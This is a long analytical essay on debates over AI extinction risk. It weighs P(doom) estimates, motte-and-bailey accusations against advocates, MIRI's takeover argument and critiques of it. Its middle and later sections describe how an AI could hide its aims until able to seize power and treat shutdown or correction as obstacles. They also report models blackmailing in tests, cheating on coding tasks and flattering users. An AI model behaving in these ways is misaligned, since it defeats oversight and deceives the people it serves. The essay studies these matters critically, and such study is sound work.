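People who took the danger seriously disagreed widely about its size. Alexander's *Why I Am Not (As Much Of) A Doomer (As Some People)* (March 2023) listed some of their estimates and put his own at about 33 percent. The table adds other figures from the same people or from a repeat of the same survey, where available.

| Person or group | Alexander's list, March 2023 | Other figure |
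|---|---|---|
| Scott Aaronson, computer scientist | 2% | 5–50% (October 2026) |
| William MacAskill, philosopher | 3% | 1–10% (2025) |
| Median machine learning researcher in a survey | 5–10% | 5% (late 2023) |
| Paul Christiano, alignment researcher | 10–20% | About 50% (April 2023) |
| Average person working on AI alignment | About 30% | |
| Eli Lifland, forecaster | 35% | |
| Holden Karnofsky, grant-maker | 50% | |
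| Eliezer Yudkowsky | Over 90% | Over 95% (undated) |

A probability of 2 percent is odds of 1 to 49, and 90 percent is odds of 9 to 1, so the odds at the two ends of the list differ by a factor of 441. This is a wider gap than in the forum dispute, where the odds at 5 and 95 percent differ by a factor of 361. People whose estimates differ this much agree on very little beyond the modest claim.

The estimates differ partly because people were answering different questions. Alexander introduced the list as a disagreement about human extinction, but MacAskill's 3 percent was for a takeover by misaligned AI this century, which people might survive. Alexander noted that Karnofsky's 50 percent was an answer to only a "somewhat related question".

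In April 2023, Christiano gave about a 20 percent chance that building powerful AI would lead to human extinction and about a 20 percent chance that it would lead to an AI takeover, with some overlap between the two. He gave about a 50 percent chance that humanity would somehow have irreversibly damaged its future within ten years of building it. The 50 percent in the table is this broader estimate, not his estimate for extinction.

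Aaronson later gave a range of 5 to 50 percent, depending on what counts as doom, and he included people ruining themselves with AI among the causes. His apparent jump from 2 percent may therefore reflect a broader question as much as a change of mind.

The definitions were still unsettled in September 2026, when Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reported that Hinton's estimate was 10 to 20 percent and that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, put the chance of a catastrophic outcome at 10 to 25 percent. Hinton called such numbers wild guesses that convey a "gut feeling". Blake Richards, one of the Montreal critics, has compared them to a poll of palaeontologists about the colour of a dinosaur, where averaging the answers doesn't produce evidence if none of the palaeontologists has any real evidence.

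Reporters can make a bold claim sound modest even when the person who made it has not softened it. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026) reported an estimate by Evan Hubinger. Axios, covering the researchers' warnings the same week, described them as acknowledging a "non-zero chance". A chance of one in a million is also non-zero, so a reader of that phrase would have missed how alarmed Hubinger was.

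### What "global priority" means

In July 2023, Richards, Blaise Agüera y Arcas, Guillaume Lajoie and Dhanya Sridhar published *The Illusion Of AI’s Existential Risk*. Agüera y Arcas worked at Google, and the other three worked at Mila, the Quebec AI institute to which Bengio also belonged. The four accepted that flawed AI systems could help kill millions of people and that extinction by a superintelligence "is not an impossibility". But they considered extinction by a rogue AI, meaning one that acts on its own, extremely unlikely, and they denied that it belonged beside climate change, nuclear war and pandemics as a global priority.

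Richards and colleagues begin their case for "unlikely" by noting that one species wipes out another by competing for the same resources, hunting it, or changing its environment. AI was doing none of these to people. It relied on them for electricity, chips and repairs, so a superintelligence would have reason to keep people alive until machines could run the whole economy, from mines to chip factories. That would require great advances in robotics and a long series of visible steps. The researchers call these steps checkpoints, at which people could notice the danger and intervene.

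Alexander had agreed that a hostile AI would need people for a while. If it killed them too soon, he wrote, the power stations would stop and it would shut down, so it would have to wait until robots ran industry or invent tiny self-copying machines that could replace it. But he was less sure that anyone would get a warning. An AI with the wrong aims might behave perfectly while people gave it control of more and more of the economy, like a Soviet agent who spends years posing as a patriotic American. The essay's argument depends on people treating each step towards automation as a checkpoint where they stop and think, and these checkpoints are much less useful if each step looks like a success.

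The essay also compares worry about rogue AI to Pascal's wager, the argument that one should believe in God, however unlikely his existence, because the penalty for wrongly disbelieving is infinite. An infinite penalty multiplied by any probability above zero is still infinite, so it would outrank every ordinary problem. The essay rightly rejects this reasoning, but the case for making AI risk a priority doesn't need it. With eight billion people alive, a 1 percent chance of extinction amounts to 80 million expected deaths. The comparison therefore adds little unless the probability is tiny, and that depends on the checkpoints.

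Their complaint about priorities depends less on how likely extinction is. Governments can pass only so many laws, researchers have limited time, and the public can attend to only a few dangers at once. Richards and colleagues argue that focusing on extinction would draw attention away from surveillance, biased decisions and workers' livelihoods. Rules written for one danger can also make another harder to address. For instance, restricting the open release of AI models might help contain a rogue system, but it could also make companies less transparent and strengthen monopolies.

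Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023), in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, objected that a global priority must be urgent as well as important, and they doubted that extinction from AI was as pressing as the war in Ukraine or the pandemic. Hendrycks had anticipated this objection in the press release, recalling that the public had not been thinking about pandemics before COVID-19. His answer works if preparation takes a long time, because a distant danger may then need attention now, but it doesn't show that AI needs as much attention as a danger already under way.

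Richards explained his own objection that September, when he, Sridhar and Lajoie gave an interview to a member of the AI safety community who wanted to understand their criticism. He was glad that some people studied extinction from AI, and he did not object to conferences and funding for it. But he took a "global priority" to mean something like global warming, on which every government spends heavily and which shapes regulation everywhere. He also thought that politicians remember only a few points from any discussion. He expected them to remember extinction, and worried that they might then forget that current models were too biased to use in mortgage decisions.

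Richards would have supported a statement that extinction from AI "is something that researchers need to consider". His version keeps the word "extinction" and is no more precise about probability, but it changes who should act, from the world to researchers, and how much they should do. His objection, then, was to the priority the original gave the risk, and asking him whether he denied the risk would not have answered it.

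Schneier read the statement in almost the opposite way. He wrote that society could surely spend as much effort on AI as it does on future pandemics, and called this "a really low bar". He had in mind how little governments do about pandemics, whereas Richards was thinking of how much they do about the climate, which the statement doesn't mention. Hendrycks's press comment favours a more demanding reading than Schneier's, since he called for as much effort as the world had put into reducing the risks of nuclear war. The signatories agreed on the wording without settling how much spending or regulation it called for.

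The interviewer asked the three researchers whether their reasoning would also have told people to ignore greenhouse gases and deal only with the present harms of climate change. They answered that scientists understand what emissions do and agree that the remedy is to emit less, whereas experts disagree about whether pausing AI development would make anyone safer. Richards thought AI was about where climate science had been in the 1970s. He accepted that cutting emissions earlier would have made today's transition easier, but said that restricting industry too early would have deprived people of many of its benefits. This disagreement about when to act on incomplete evidence would remain even if everyone spoke precisely.

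### Rogue AI and people using AI

Sridhar reported a motte-and-bailey about who causes the catastrophe. Someone begins by describing an AI system that has its own goals and turns on humanity. When she doubts this, they switch to blaming a human organisation that uses a powerful AI. At the start of the interview, all three researchers asked to speak of "rogue AI takeover" instead of existential risk, because they had found that people changed the subject.

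Evidence of misuse is poor evidence of rogue AI, but a speaker may worry about both, and the statement's phrase "extinction from AI" covers both. If she is honestly combining the two risks rather than switching between them, her total estimate should fall when one part of it does. Suppose she puts the probability of extinction at 20 percent, with 15 points from rogue AI and 5 from misuse, and Sridhar persuades her that rogue AI deserves only 1 point. Her total should fall to 6 percent. If she says "but people could misuse it" and stays at 20, she is using misuse to defend an estimate that was based mostly on rogue AI.

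Sridhar named nobody who had done this, so the charge remains unproved against any particular person. The essay she co-wrote has a related weakness, because it opens by quoting the statement but then argues almost entirely against extinction by a rogue superintelligence, only one of the dangers the signatories might have had in mind. The essay does discuss weapons and misuse, and it explains clearly which scenario it is attacking. But a reader who accepts everything it says about rogue AI could still agree with the statement, believing that people might use AI to destroy themselves.

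### Harm and extinction

Lajoie's complaint was about the severity of the outcome. He said that when he explains why extinction doesn't greatly worry him, people typically bring up risks that are "not existential, but which are very bad", and imply that he denies those too. In fact, he expects that AI could do many kinds of grave harm.

Ruth made this move at the town meeting when she asked Daniel whether he thought AI was perfectly safe. It replaces a claim Lajoie doubts with one he accepts, and attributes to him a foolish view he doesn't hold. Lajoie may have found it so irritating because an advocate can do both in a single question. His account is one-sided, and there is no record of the conversations, but he describes the pattern precisely enough for a listener to recognise it.

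Mentioning a lesser harm is not always an evasion. After the statement appeared, one forum user complained that people were discussing the "risk of extinction" in terms of deepfakes, biased algorithms and unemployment. Another replied that some of these could be steps towards extinction, because an AI that can impersonate anyone could trick people into helping it. That is a proper argument if the speaker also explains how deception would give the AI control of something lethal, and how that would lead to everyone's death. Without those steps, a fake video of a politician is not evidence of extinction risk.

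### Disempowerment as the motte

The word "existential" allows a subtler retreat because it covers disempowerment as well as extinction. The forum post *Levels of Doom* treats extinction as the bailey and "disempowerment or worse" as the motte. Someone who fears extinction may call the danger an existential risk, a claim that is easier to defend because it includes futures in which people survive.

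But the listener may not mind those futures. As the post points out, many people feel they have little power now and are content. Such a person can agree that AI might leave humanity without control and picture a life much like her present one, with machines in charge instead of politicians. If the advocate then counts her as worried about extinction, he has misunderstood her and gained nothing. Partly for this reason, the post recommends using one label only for the danger that everyone will die.

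*Levels of Doom* also explains why the retreat may concede little. Yudkowsky presents his arguments as arguments for extinction, but the author thinks most of the reasoning would survive even if Yudkowsky were wrong on one point and some AI systems cared about people just enough to keep them alive. On this view, the reasoning would still make disempowerment or something worse close to inevitable. If disempowerment is about as bad as extinction, an objection that rules out only extinction would therefore miss the point.

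Whether survival without control is about as bad as extinction depends on what one values. The author has a demanding idea of a good future, in which biological humans are free to become far more capable beings with no permanent ceiling on how much they matter. Some futures that many people would gladly accept, with long and comfortable lives under the care of machines, fall short of that. A parent who mainly fears that her children will be killed has good reason to see survival without control as a large improvement, but someone who cares most about humanity's long-run freedom may not.

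An advocate can honestly say, "You may be right that it would leave some of us alive, but I think that would be nearly as terrible, and here is why." He has then conceded the extinction claim and is defending a different one. He should also give a different number for the new claim if he has one, as Christiano did. He can't honestly win the argument about disempowerment and then go back to telling audiences that everyone will die.

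The same post describes the manoeuvre among people who welcome superintelligence. A successionist hopes for superintelligence for its own sake, even at some risk that humanity will not survive it. If he tells the public only that it will bring abundance and stability, he is defending a pleasant claim in place of one that would horrify most listeners.

The 2023 statement was more careful on this point than much of the commentary about it. The Center wrote "extinction", which has one plain meaning, while Roose opened his report by describing an "existential threat".

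### A fair use of the signatures

At the time of signing, the sentence honestly stated what people with different estimates all accepted. Shackel's point about adherents of a doctrine does not support the critics here, because the signatories endorsed a single sentence, not a doctrine. The Center had also told the press that it had left out the points of disagreement.

The charge is harder to dismiss for Hendrycks, who organised the modest statement but had come close to the strong claim himself by December 2023. He then put his P(doom) above 80 percent, up from about 20 percent two years earlier. His estimate would count against him if he had answered doubts about it by pointing to the signatures, or had told audiences that the signatories shared it. There is no sign that he did either. Campaigners often ask for less than they believe so that more people can join, and this misleads nobody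 as long as they accurately report what the others agreed to.

A signatory who commented on *Statement on AI Extinction* shows the statement's full text, with selected names, in most talks to charities, business leaders and government officials. That is fair evidence for an audience that thinks only cranks worry about extinction. It would be misuse if the speaker then claimed that extinction was likely and cited the names when a sceptical official asked why, because many of those people might put the chance at a few percent, and at least one doesn't believe in it at all. The same standard applies to MIRI, which has cited the statement while making a far stronger claim.

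The signatures are also weak support for any particular policy. Commenters on the same forum post disagreed about delaying AI, which would postpone benefits such as treatments for ageing. One argued that a year's delay would be worth it if it reduced the chance of doom by two percentage points, because by the commenter's estimate about 2 percent of people die each year. (The true figure is under 1 percent, which makes the case for delay easier.) The commenter, whose own P(doom) was 70 percent, thought a two-point reduction would be very easy to achieve. For someone whose P(doom) is 2 percent, the delay would have to remove the entire risk. Another commenter added that a person with a P(doom) of 10 percent might refuse to join a campaign for delay because nobody could control how long the delay would last. All of these people could sign the 2023 sentence, so anyone who cites it in favour of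 a delay still has to argue for one.

Critics can misuse the list too. They attack a weak man if they attribute Yudkowsky's 90 percent to the 350 signatories, or if they quote Schneier's second thoughts as proof that the rest didn't mean it.

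## "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies" and the openly stated strong claim

In September 2025 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book whose announcement the LessWrong critic had quoted in May. The book is the hardest case for a motte-and-bailey charge because its title is the strong claim. To support the charge, a critic has to show that Yudkowsky and Soares retreated to a milder claim when challenged.

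### What the title leaves out

The title shortens the claim the critic quoted, that everyone on Earth will die if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like current techniques. BroBible's *Scientists Warn ‘Everyone, Everywhere’ Will Die Once Artificial Superintelligence Is Developed* quotes the full version, which adds the condition that the builders also rely on something "remotely like the present understanding of AI".

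The conditions limit the claim to superintelligence, so it does not mean that today's chatbots will kill everyone. They also limit it to present methods, in which developers train a neural network, a huge collection of numbers that a computer adjusts automatically until the network performs well, instead of writing the system's rules themselves. Finally, the claim assumes that people understand the result about as poorly as they do now. MIRI expects that there are ways in principle to build AI without the defects it worries about, though it calls this a long-term hope. If researchers found one, the claim would no longer apply.

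Elsewhere the strong claim is that extinction would be the likely result, but in this sentence it is that extinction will happen. "We do not mean that as hyperbole," the authors write, in a line quoted by Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*. The review overstates their position when it describes them as believing that AI research will "inevitably" produce superintelligent machines, which will inevitably kill everyone. The second part is a fair summary, but the first drops the condition that someone builds superintelligence. The authors are campaigning for a halt, which they would have little reason to do if they thought superintelligence was inevitable.

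Yudkowsky has his own reasons for speaking in conditionals. In *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”* he complains that people who give the same p(doom) may have very different ideas of how things work, and that a useful estimate has to depend on what people do. He would rather ask someone for the minimum policy they think would prevent extinction. This is a good question for a speaker who may be switching between claims, because someone who answers "better testing" and someone who answers "a worldwide ban" could both say that AI is an existential risk while meaning different things by it.

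### The Time article

Yudkowsky had not always been so direct. Kraus (2025) recalls in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* that on 1 April 2022 Yudkowsky announced that MIRI's new strategy was "death with dignity", because humanity obviously wasn't going to solve the alignment problem "or even try very hard". (The alignment problem is how to get an AI system to pursue the aims its makers intend.) Kraus calls the post "ostensibly" an April Fool's joke, and publishing on that date lets a writer claim to have been joking if readers object.

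Yudkowsky's 2023 Time magazine article, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down*, left him no weaker claim to retreat to. He wrote that if AI development went ahead, "everyone will die, including children who did not choose this". He called for an international moratorium and said that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. He argued that a milder warning would not be enough, because politicians will grant a request that large only if they realise that carrying on as usual means their own children will die too.

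Many advocates leave a gap between the danger they describe and the policy they want, but Yudkowsky said outright that his policy needs the strong claim. Readers who think extinction is unlikely can therefore see at once that his article gives them little reason to support airstrikes.

On LessWrong, one commenter objected that no existing argument was rigorous enough to justify saying "everyone will die" without expressing any uncertainty. The commenter also objected to a passage in which the "insider conversation" is about watching a daughter lose her first tooth and thinking that she won't get a chance to grow up. The commenter said that this conversation took place in one insider's family, and that this insider was at the extreme end of opinion. The second objection matters more here. A writer may state his own view as strongly as he likes, but "insider" suggests that people in the field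 generally share it, and most estimates circulating that spring were far lower than his.

A defender of the article asked whether the commenter would demand the same disclaimers from companies that talk about building AGI as if people will still be alive afterwards. The defender also thought the passage would leave the public better informed, since most people building AGI probably consider extinction a serious possibility, "maybe" above 5 percent or so. But someone who puts the chance at 5 percent does not expect to lose a daughter, so the defender was using the modest claim to defend the strong one. The defender did agree that Yudkowsky should have included some disclaimers.

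Readers responded similarly to the passage on airstrikes. One commenter said it was "not in any way a call for violence". Others pointed out that it meant bombing a country that had never joined the agreement. Another then granted that it was, strictly speaking, a conditional call for violence, but thought the phrase was misleading for ordinary treaty enforcement. These readers were improving Yudkowsky's words for him, as in the iron man that Aikin and Casey describe, so he can't be blamed for their retreat.

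### How "The Problem" uses the extinction statement

MIRI's essay *The Problem*, posted on its website in February 2025 and on LessWrong that August, argues for the same conclusion. Near the start, it reproduces the 2023 extinction statement and notes that senior researchers widely endorsed it. The next sentence gives MIRI's own belief that if researchers build superintelligence with anything like present methods, "the expected outcome is human extinction". Later, the essay says that MIRI's research leadership would put the chance of extinction at "upward of 90%" without an aggressive policy response in the near term.

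A hurried reader could take the statement as support for what follows, although its signatories never agreed that extinction was likely. One way to test whether MIRI relies on the statement is to delete it and see whether the argument is missing a step.

The argument's first claim is that AI progress will not stop at human ability. Its second is that a superintelligence would very probably pursue goals with great persistence. MIRI's example is Stockfish, a chess program that never eases off and changes its plans whenever an opponent blocks them. Long, complicated jobs in the real world need the same persistence, and developers are trying to build systems that can do them. Such a system would treat anyone who tried to switch it off or change its goals as an obstacle.

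MIRI next argues that the AI's goals would very probably be wrong. Developers can reward behaviour they observe, but they can't check what aims lie behind it. Natural selection "trained" humans to leave descendants, but it produced a liking for sweet and fatty food, which was a good guide to nutrition until people invented junk food. MIRI says testing doesn't solve this, because an AI could lie low until it had a chance to seize power, a strategy so obvious that even fairly unintelligent people manage it.

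The last part of the argument is that wrong goals would be lethal. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more matter, energy and control, and people both use those resources and might build a rival machine. MIRI rejects the idea that the machine would do better by trading with people than by getting rid of them, noting that people didn't go on trading with horses once they had cars. This doesn't fully answer the point Richards and colleagues made about dependence, which concerns the years before machines can replace the people they depend on. To argue that a superintelligence could win, MIRI asks readers to imagine a small nation of brilliant scientists thinking ten thousand times faster than people, or about two hundred years of thought every week. It accepts that experiments would slow them down.

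This argument never mentions the extinction statement and doesn't depend on it. The signatories appear once more, rather out of place, in the discussion of whether AI will stop at human level. There MIRI quotes Hinton giving a 10 percent chance that AI will wipe out humanity within 20 years, and then saying in 2024 that he thought the existential threat was above 50 percent. If MIRI were trying to present the signatures as support for its own 90 percent, it would have done better to leave out the 10 percent figure. MIRI uses the statement to persuade readers that the subject is respectable, and on this text the charge fails, although MIRI could have prevented the confusion by adding that most signatories would not go nearly so far.

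The conditional claim assumes the first step, that superintelligence arrives, so it depends on the other four: the system pursues goals persistently, the goals are the wrong ones, they lead it to act in ways that would wipe people out, and it is able to do so. If each has a 90 percent chance given the ones before it, the chance that all four hold is about 66 percent (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). For the total to reach 90 percent, the steps must average more than 97 percent each. MIRI would reply that there are many routes to disaster, so the failure of one step might not save anyone. But a reader who finds each step only very likely has good reason to accept that superintelligence would probably cause extinction and still reject the book's title.

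The risk also depends on how long the step from nearly human AI to superintelligence is likely to take. In the comments on the LessWrong version, somebody suggested that people might have three years to work with nearly human AI first. One view was that this made an AI takeover look about three times less likely. Applied to MIRI's figure, that would cut 90 percent to 30, which is below an even chance but still alarming. Another commenter doubted that anyone could model such a period with much confidence, and compared this with the intuition that leads MIRI to speak of "default outcomes". That phrase can mean either what happens if nobody intervenes or what will probably happen, and a listener may not notice which is meant.

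MIRI has not always used the strong wording in its headings. MIRI's (2024) print briefing opens with the claim that developing superintelligence "poses an imminent risk of human extinction". MIRI's *Briefing on Extinction-Level AI Threats*, an undated web version, instead calls extinction the "default consequence". Someone who put the risk at 5 percent could accept the first heading but not the second. Still, an organisation may word a heading in two ways for many reasons, and this would be a retreat only if MIRI had offered the weaker wording when asked to defend the stronger.

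The essay also offers a milder policy, an "off switch", meaning the hardware tracking and chain of command that governments would need to shut down advanced AI projects. MIRI says openly that it hopes this will win broader support in the near term than a full ban, because it would also help with smaller mishaps such as a wave of misinformation from bots. It adds that the switch can prevent extinction only if governments use it to stop progress toward superintelligence in time. Because MIRI states this aim, people who support the switch as protection against smaller mishaps can't complain later that the aim was hidden.

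### The case against softer messages

Yudkowsky and Soares, in *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, answer people who think campaigners should talk about job losses, terrorism or the water that data centres use instead of extinction. They give four reasons for disagreeing. First, changing the subject would be dishonest, and people are good at noticing when an argument isn't the speaker's real one. Second, it is probably unnecessary, because officials respond better to frank talk than campaigners expect. Third, rules against deepfakes would not stop anyone from building superintelligence. Fourth, there may be no time to move the public gradually from familiar dangers to the unfamiliar one.

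Soares (2025), in *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, makes the argument at greater length and more angrily. At a dinner with an elected official, he urged the other guests to speak their minds, and the boldest concern they raised was that future AI might help Iranians work out how to make nuclear material. The official replied that he had much bigger worries. He feared that AI would improve itself to superintelligence and wipe everyone out, starting in perhaps three years.

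Soares's main example is SB 1047, a California bill that would have more or less required AI companies to file annual safety reports. He had advised its drafters to be much more explicit about extinction. After the governor vetoed the bill, one drafter concluded that it had been slightly too controversial. Soares concluded that it had been too timid, since opponents of such regulation treated it as an ordinary attempt to burden a young industry. He asks why people who really believed that everyone was going to die would propose annual paperwork. He admits that he and the drafter had each found a way to read the same events as confirmation, so the evidence did not settle their disagreement.

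In the comments, Soares comes close to describing a motte-and-bailey himself. Another commenter had said that the bill's supporters were quite happy to call it ridiculous that AI companies face no constraints that might reduce "extreme risks from their work". Soares thought even that sentence cowardly, because it lets a speaker "pretend the risks are tiny on Monday and large on Tuesday". His complaint is about vagueness, since a speaker can use a phrase like "extreme risks" to make the modest claim to a sceptical committee and the strong claim to supporters.

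He also thinks the soft message damages the speaker's credibility. Someone who talks to a member of Congress only about biological weapons this year, and then says next year that everyone is going to die, will look as if he was hiding something or has stopped thinking clearly.

One commenter strongly agreed with Soares that people should not sound ashamed of their concerns, but said he didn't believe the claim in the book's title. He suggested that people could just as well state with confidence that there is a real way for AI to cause an existential catastrophe and that society should do more about it. Someone who believes only this more modest claim and says so is still following Soares's advice, since he is asking people to say what they think.

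Another commenter thought it was a mistake to treat a belief as obvious when the audience doesn't, because listeners then wonder whether the speaker thinks they are idiots and lose the chance to say "actually that's not obvious". Soares replied that he didn't want anyone to pretend. The same commenter doubted that a stronger SB 1047 would have won over any opponents, and thought opinion in Washington had shifted almost entirely because AI had become more capable. Soares answered that officials had been receptive since the summer of 2023. He recalled advising at the time that a franker bill would be less likely to pass but would help the public conversation more, though he acknowledged that this might be hindsight.

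Soares had suggested that people who disagree about whether the risk is 25 or 90 percent could all at least say that the race is ridiculous and should stop. The hardest objection to answer came from a commenter with what he called "the 25% perspective", who couldn't honestly say this because he thought a movement to stop AI might make many possible futures worse. He compared it to Iranian leftists who argued for ending the Shah's regime. They were right about the regime but had not thought enough about what might replace it. So the agreement that Soares wanted campaigners to lead with is narrower than he supposed.

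A newcomer to the forum argued for starting with jobs, deepfakes and the concentration of power, and moving on to extinction once people were listening. A former believer in that strategy replied, from about a year's experience at the campaign group PauseAI, that it hadn't worked. The idea had been that people who joined for any reason would come to fear extinction, much as people who become vegan for the environment often come to accept the moral case. But when the organisers of a Facebook group of 80,000 artists opposed to generative AI shared PauseAI's material, nobody took it up. This recollection shows that some campaigners deliberately tried to recruit people on one claim in the hope of moving them to another, as Soares said, though one person's experience can't show that the approach always fails.

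### Endorsements and appearances

Before the book came out, Soares and Yudkowsky approached about seven national security professionals, of whom five praised it strongly, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time. Soares calls this solid evidence that people are ready to hear about the danger if someone speaks bluntly.

The book's endorsers support claims of different strengths. On Yudkowsky and Soares's page about discussing extinction, Jon Wolfsthal, a former national security adviser, calls the book a compelling case that superhuman AI "would almost certainly lead to global human annihilation". Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve, recommends it as an account of the risks that advanced AI "could pose". John Shanahan, a retired general who ran the Pentagon's AI centre, is sceptical that the current course will lead to extinction but supports prudent precautions.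 Yudkowsky and Soares include his doubts alongside the praise. Soares treats the endorsements as a sign that people will listen, which is fair. If he answered a doubter by citing Bernanke, he would be using Bernanke's modest claim to support the book's stronger one.

Soares does recommend something close to that. In *A case for courage*, he says that campaigners can speak with authority because Nobel laureates, heads of AI companies and the most cited researchers say there is "a real issue here". They can ask a dismissive listener what he thinks he knows that these experts don't. That is a good question if the listener has said that the whole subject is science fiction. But if he has said that AI may be dangerous but probably won't kill everyone, many of those experts agree with him, and the campaigner would be giving the answer that Ruth gave Daniel at the first town meeting. Soares doesn't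 distinguish the two situations. His advice would meet the third condition of the test in one of them, but it isn't a record of an actual conversation.

Soares didn't soften the claim at a Washington summit organised by Fast Company and Johns Hopkins University. *Is humanity on a collision course with AI?* reports that he called even the 25 percent estimate some experts give "wildly optimistic". He said that if people get superhuman AI pursuing ends nobody wanted, the default outcome is that "literally everybody on earth dies". A footnote to his essay has a polite version for politicians, in which the speaker still states what he believes but tells a senator that he needn't agree, offers to discuss the reasons, and proposes working together where their interests overlap.

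If either author, when challenged on the strong claim in an interview, said only that AI carries risks, that would be good evidence for the charge. The book's harshest critics have had a strong motive to find such an interview. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu quote the authors repeatedly in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, and every passage they quote states or defends the strong position.

### The critique from Mechanize

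Barnett and colleagues founded the AI company Mechanize, so they have an interest in showing that AI is safe to build, but readers can judge their arguments on their merits. They chose to answer Yudkowsky and Soares because the book is the closest thing to a standard case for doom.

Barnett and colleagues first complain that the book contains almost no evidence. In the chapter on why AI systems would acquire the wrong aims, they counted about 800 words of dialogue between two fictional aliens, more than 1,400 words about a fictional company that trains an AI named Mink, and "effectively zero empirical research". The online supplement does list six types of bad behaviour by real systems, including blackmail in tests, cheating on coding tasks, flattery, and the chatbot Grok calling itself "MechaHitler". Yudkowsky and Soares say that this is what one would expect if AI systems have alien drives.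 Barnett and colleagues reply that people do all these things, and that Hitler was himself human, so the list is better evidence for human drives than for alien ones. They add that such behaviour is rare.

S.K.'s *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom* goes through the essay by Barnett and colleagues point by point. S.K. mentions a version of ChatGPT that developed a persona obsessed with spirals and told users to post about it on Reddit, which is hard to describe as an ordinary human failing. S.K.'s better reply is that human drives would not be much comfort, because keeping AI systems that had them safe could be as hard as it would have been to keep Germans from supporting the Nazis. Someone commenting on a forum copy of the essay likewise called the word "alien" a red herring, since a single superintelligent human with selfish aims would be dangerous enough. The rarity of bad behaviour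 is less reassuring if one bad system could overpower everybody than if many others of similar strength could check it.

The second complaint is about the comparison with evolution. Developers train networks by gradient descent, which nudges every number in the network towards better performance. Natural selection could act only on genes, which hold little information compared with a brain and none of what an animal learns in its lifetime. So it is unsurprising that human tastes drifted away from what evolution selected for, and the drift is weak evidence about a method that works on the network itself. Barnett and colleagues think upbringing is a better comparison. A child raised where everyone thinks it immoral to lend money at interest will very probably come to think so too.

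This is their best argument, and it considerably weakens the junk food example. MIRI had partly anticipated it by granting that gradient descent is much less random than natural selection. But MIRI still argues that developers can score only the behaviour they see, so two sets of aims that produce the same behaviour in training get the same score, however finely the procedure can adjust the model's parameters. S.K. answers the upbringing example by noting that societies which condemned extramarital sex still had plenty of it.

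Barnett and colleagues also reject the idea that humanity gets only one try. They note that engineers made cars and planes safer by building them, watching what went wrong and making changes. They see no sharp line between a powerless AI system and one that could take over the world. They point out that Microsoft would be hard to shut down but can't conquer anybody, and argue that AI systems will pass through a similar middle stage in which people can find and correct faults. They cite the progress from GPT-1 to GPT-5, when OpenAI's models became far more obedient even though nobody had discovered a general solution.

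Yudkowsky and Soares agree that people can learn from weak systems, but they doubt that the lessons will hold for a system that could win if it rebelled. MIRI compares relying on those lessons to giving someone power in a board game, while he knows you are watching, to test whether he would abuse real power. So the disagreement is about whether a system with bad aims would give itself away before it was strong enough to succeed.

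Barnett and colleagues call the book's theory unfalsifiable. Millions of people use AI every day, they write, and rarely if ever catch a system plotting to kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares say that friendly behaviour is weak evidence because developers train systems to be friendly. Barnett and colleagues answer that a coworker who brings home-made cookies to the office might also be planning to poison everybody, but nobody should believe it without a specific reason. S.K. replies that no existing model could take over or survive without people, so it would gain nothing by trying. That is a reason not to count today's good behaviour as proof of safety. It applies equally to the progress from GPT-1 to GPT-5, because all of those systems were too weak to rebel.

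The accusation is not entirely fair to MIRI, which does make predictions about weaker systems. *The Problem* says that AI systems will appear more persistent in pursuing goals as they get better at long tasks, and that deception will become a more serious problem as their capabilities grow. Either prediction could have turned out false. But a sceptic could remain unconvinced even if both came true, because they concern whether powerful systems pursue goals and hide things, which is little evidence about whether a superintelligence would kill everyone. *Thoughts on likelihood of existential risks*, a response to the Mechanize essay, agrees that the arguments are unfalsifiable and have little evidence behind them, then adds, "This does not mean they're wrong." Its writer thinks people's estimates depend largely on their priors and how much weight they give to theory.

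Other readers also wanted arguments in place of parables. *Against If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies* accepts the comparison with evolution as an aid to intuition but says Yudkowsky and Soares mostly ignore the ways it fails. A commenter answered that the real arguments were in the online appendices. That defence isn't open to the authors, who say in *Resources for Introduction* that they wrote the book to stand on its own and cover the whole core argument.

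If Barnett and colleagues are right about all of this, Yudkowsky and Soares have made a bold claim on very poor grounds. That is a serious fault, but it isn't a motte-and-bailey. They stay in the bailey, and their critics say they can't defend it. Anyone who reads the title knows what they want him to believe and can reject it for lack of evidence. A listener who falls for a motte-and-bailey doesn't get that chance. The remedies also differ. Someone who suspects a switch should ask the speaker which claim he is defending. Yudkowsky and Soares have already answered that question, so they should be asked for better evidence instead.

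Barnett and colleagues make one accusation that comes closer to the motte-and-bailey charge. They say that Yudkowsky and Soares failed to foresee language models, or how easily developers would get them to behave in a friendly way, and that whenever new evidence seems to count against the theory, the two insist that it was always compatible with it. They suggest that Yudkowsky and Soares are either reinterpreting their old claims or made claims that were always too vague to test. To prove the first, the critics would need an old statement to compare with a newer, weaker one, and they quote none. Even then, only the reasons would have changed, since by the critics' own account the conclusion has always been total catastrophe.

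## The 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence

A month after the book came out, Soares signed the *Statement on Superintelligence*, which says far less about extinction than the book does and which he would have worded differently. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of powerful technologies, released it on 22 October 2025. The *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until scientists broadly agree that people can build it safely and keep it under control, and until the project has "strong public buy-in". Unlike the earlier disputes, which were about the gap between two predictions, this one is about the gap between a principle and what it would take to enforce it.

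A short introduction lists the worries behind the statement, from economic obsolescence to "even potential human extinction". According to the introduction, the statement is meant to make known how many experts and public figures "oppose a rush to superintelligence". Opposing a rush is a weaker position than the statement's call for a prohibition, since someone could oppose a rush and want only slower development or better testing.

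The signatories disagreed about what they had signed. In the launch announcement, Hardin's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, the AI researcher Stuart Russell said the statement was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a proposal to require adequate safety measures. In the same announcement, Max Tegmark, an MIT professor and the institute's president, said experts "want to ban it". Another signatory, writing in Asia Times, called the statement an "unequivocal call for a global ban".

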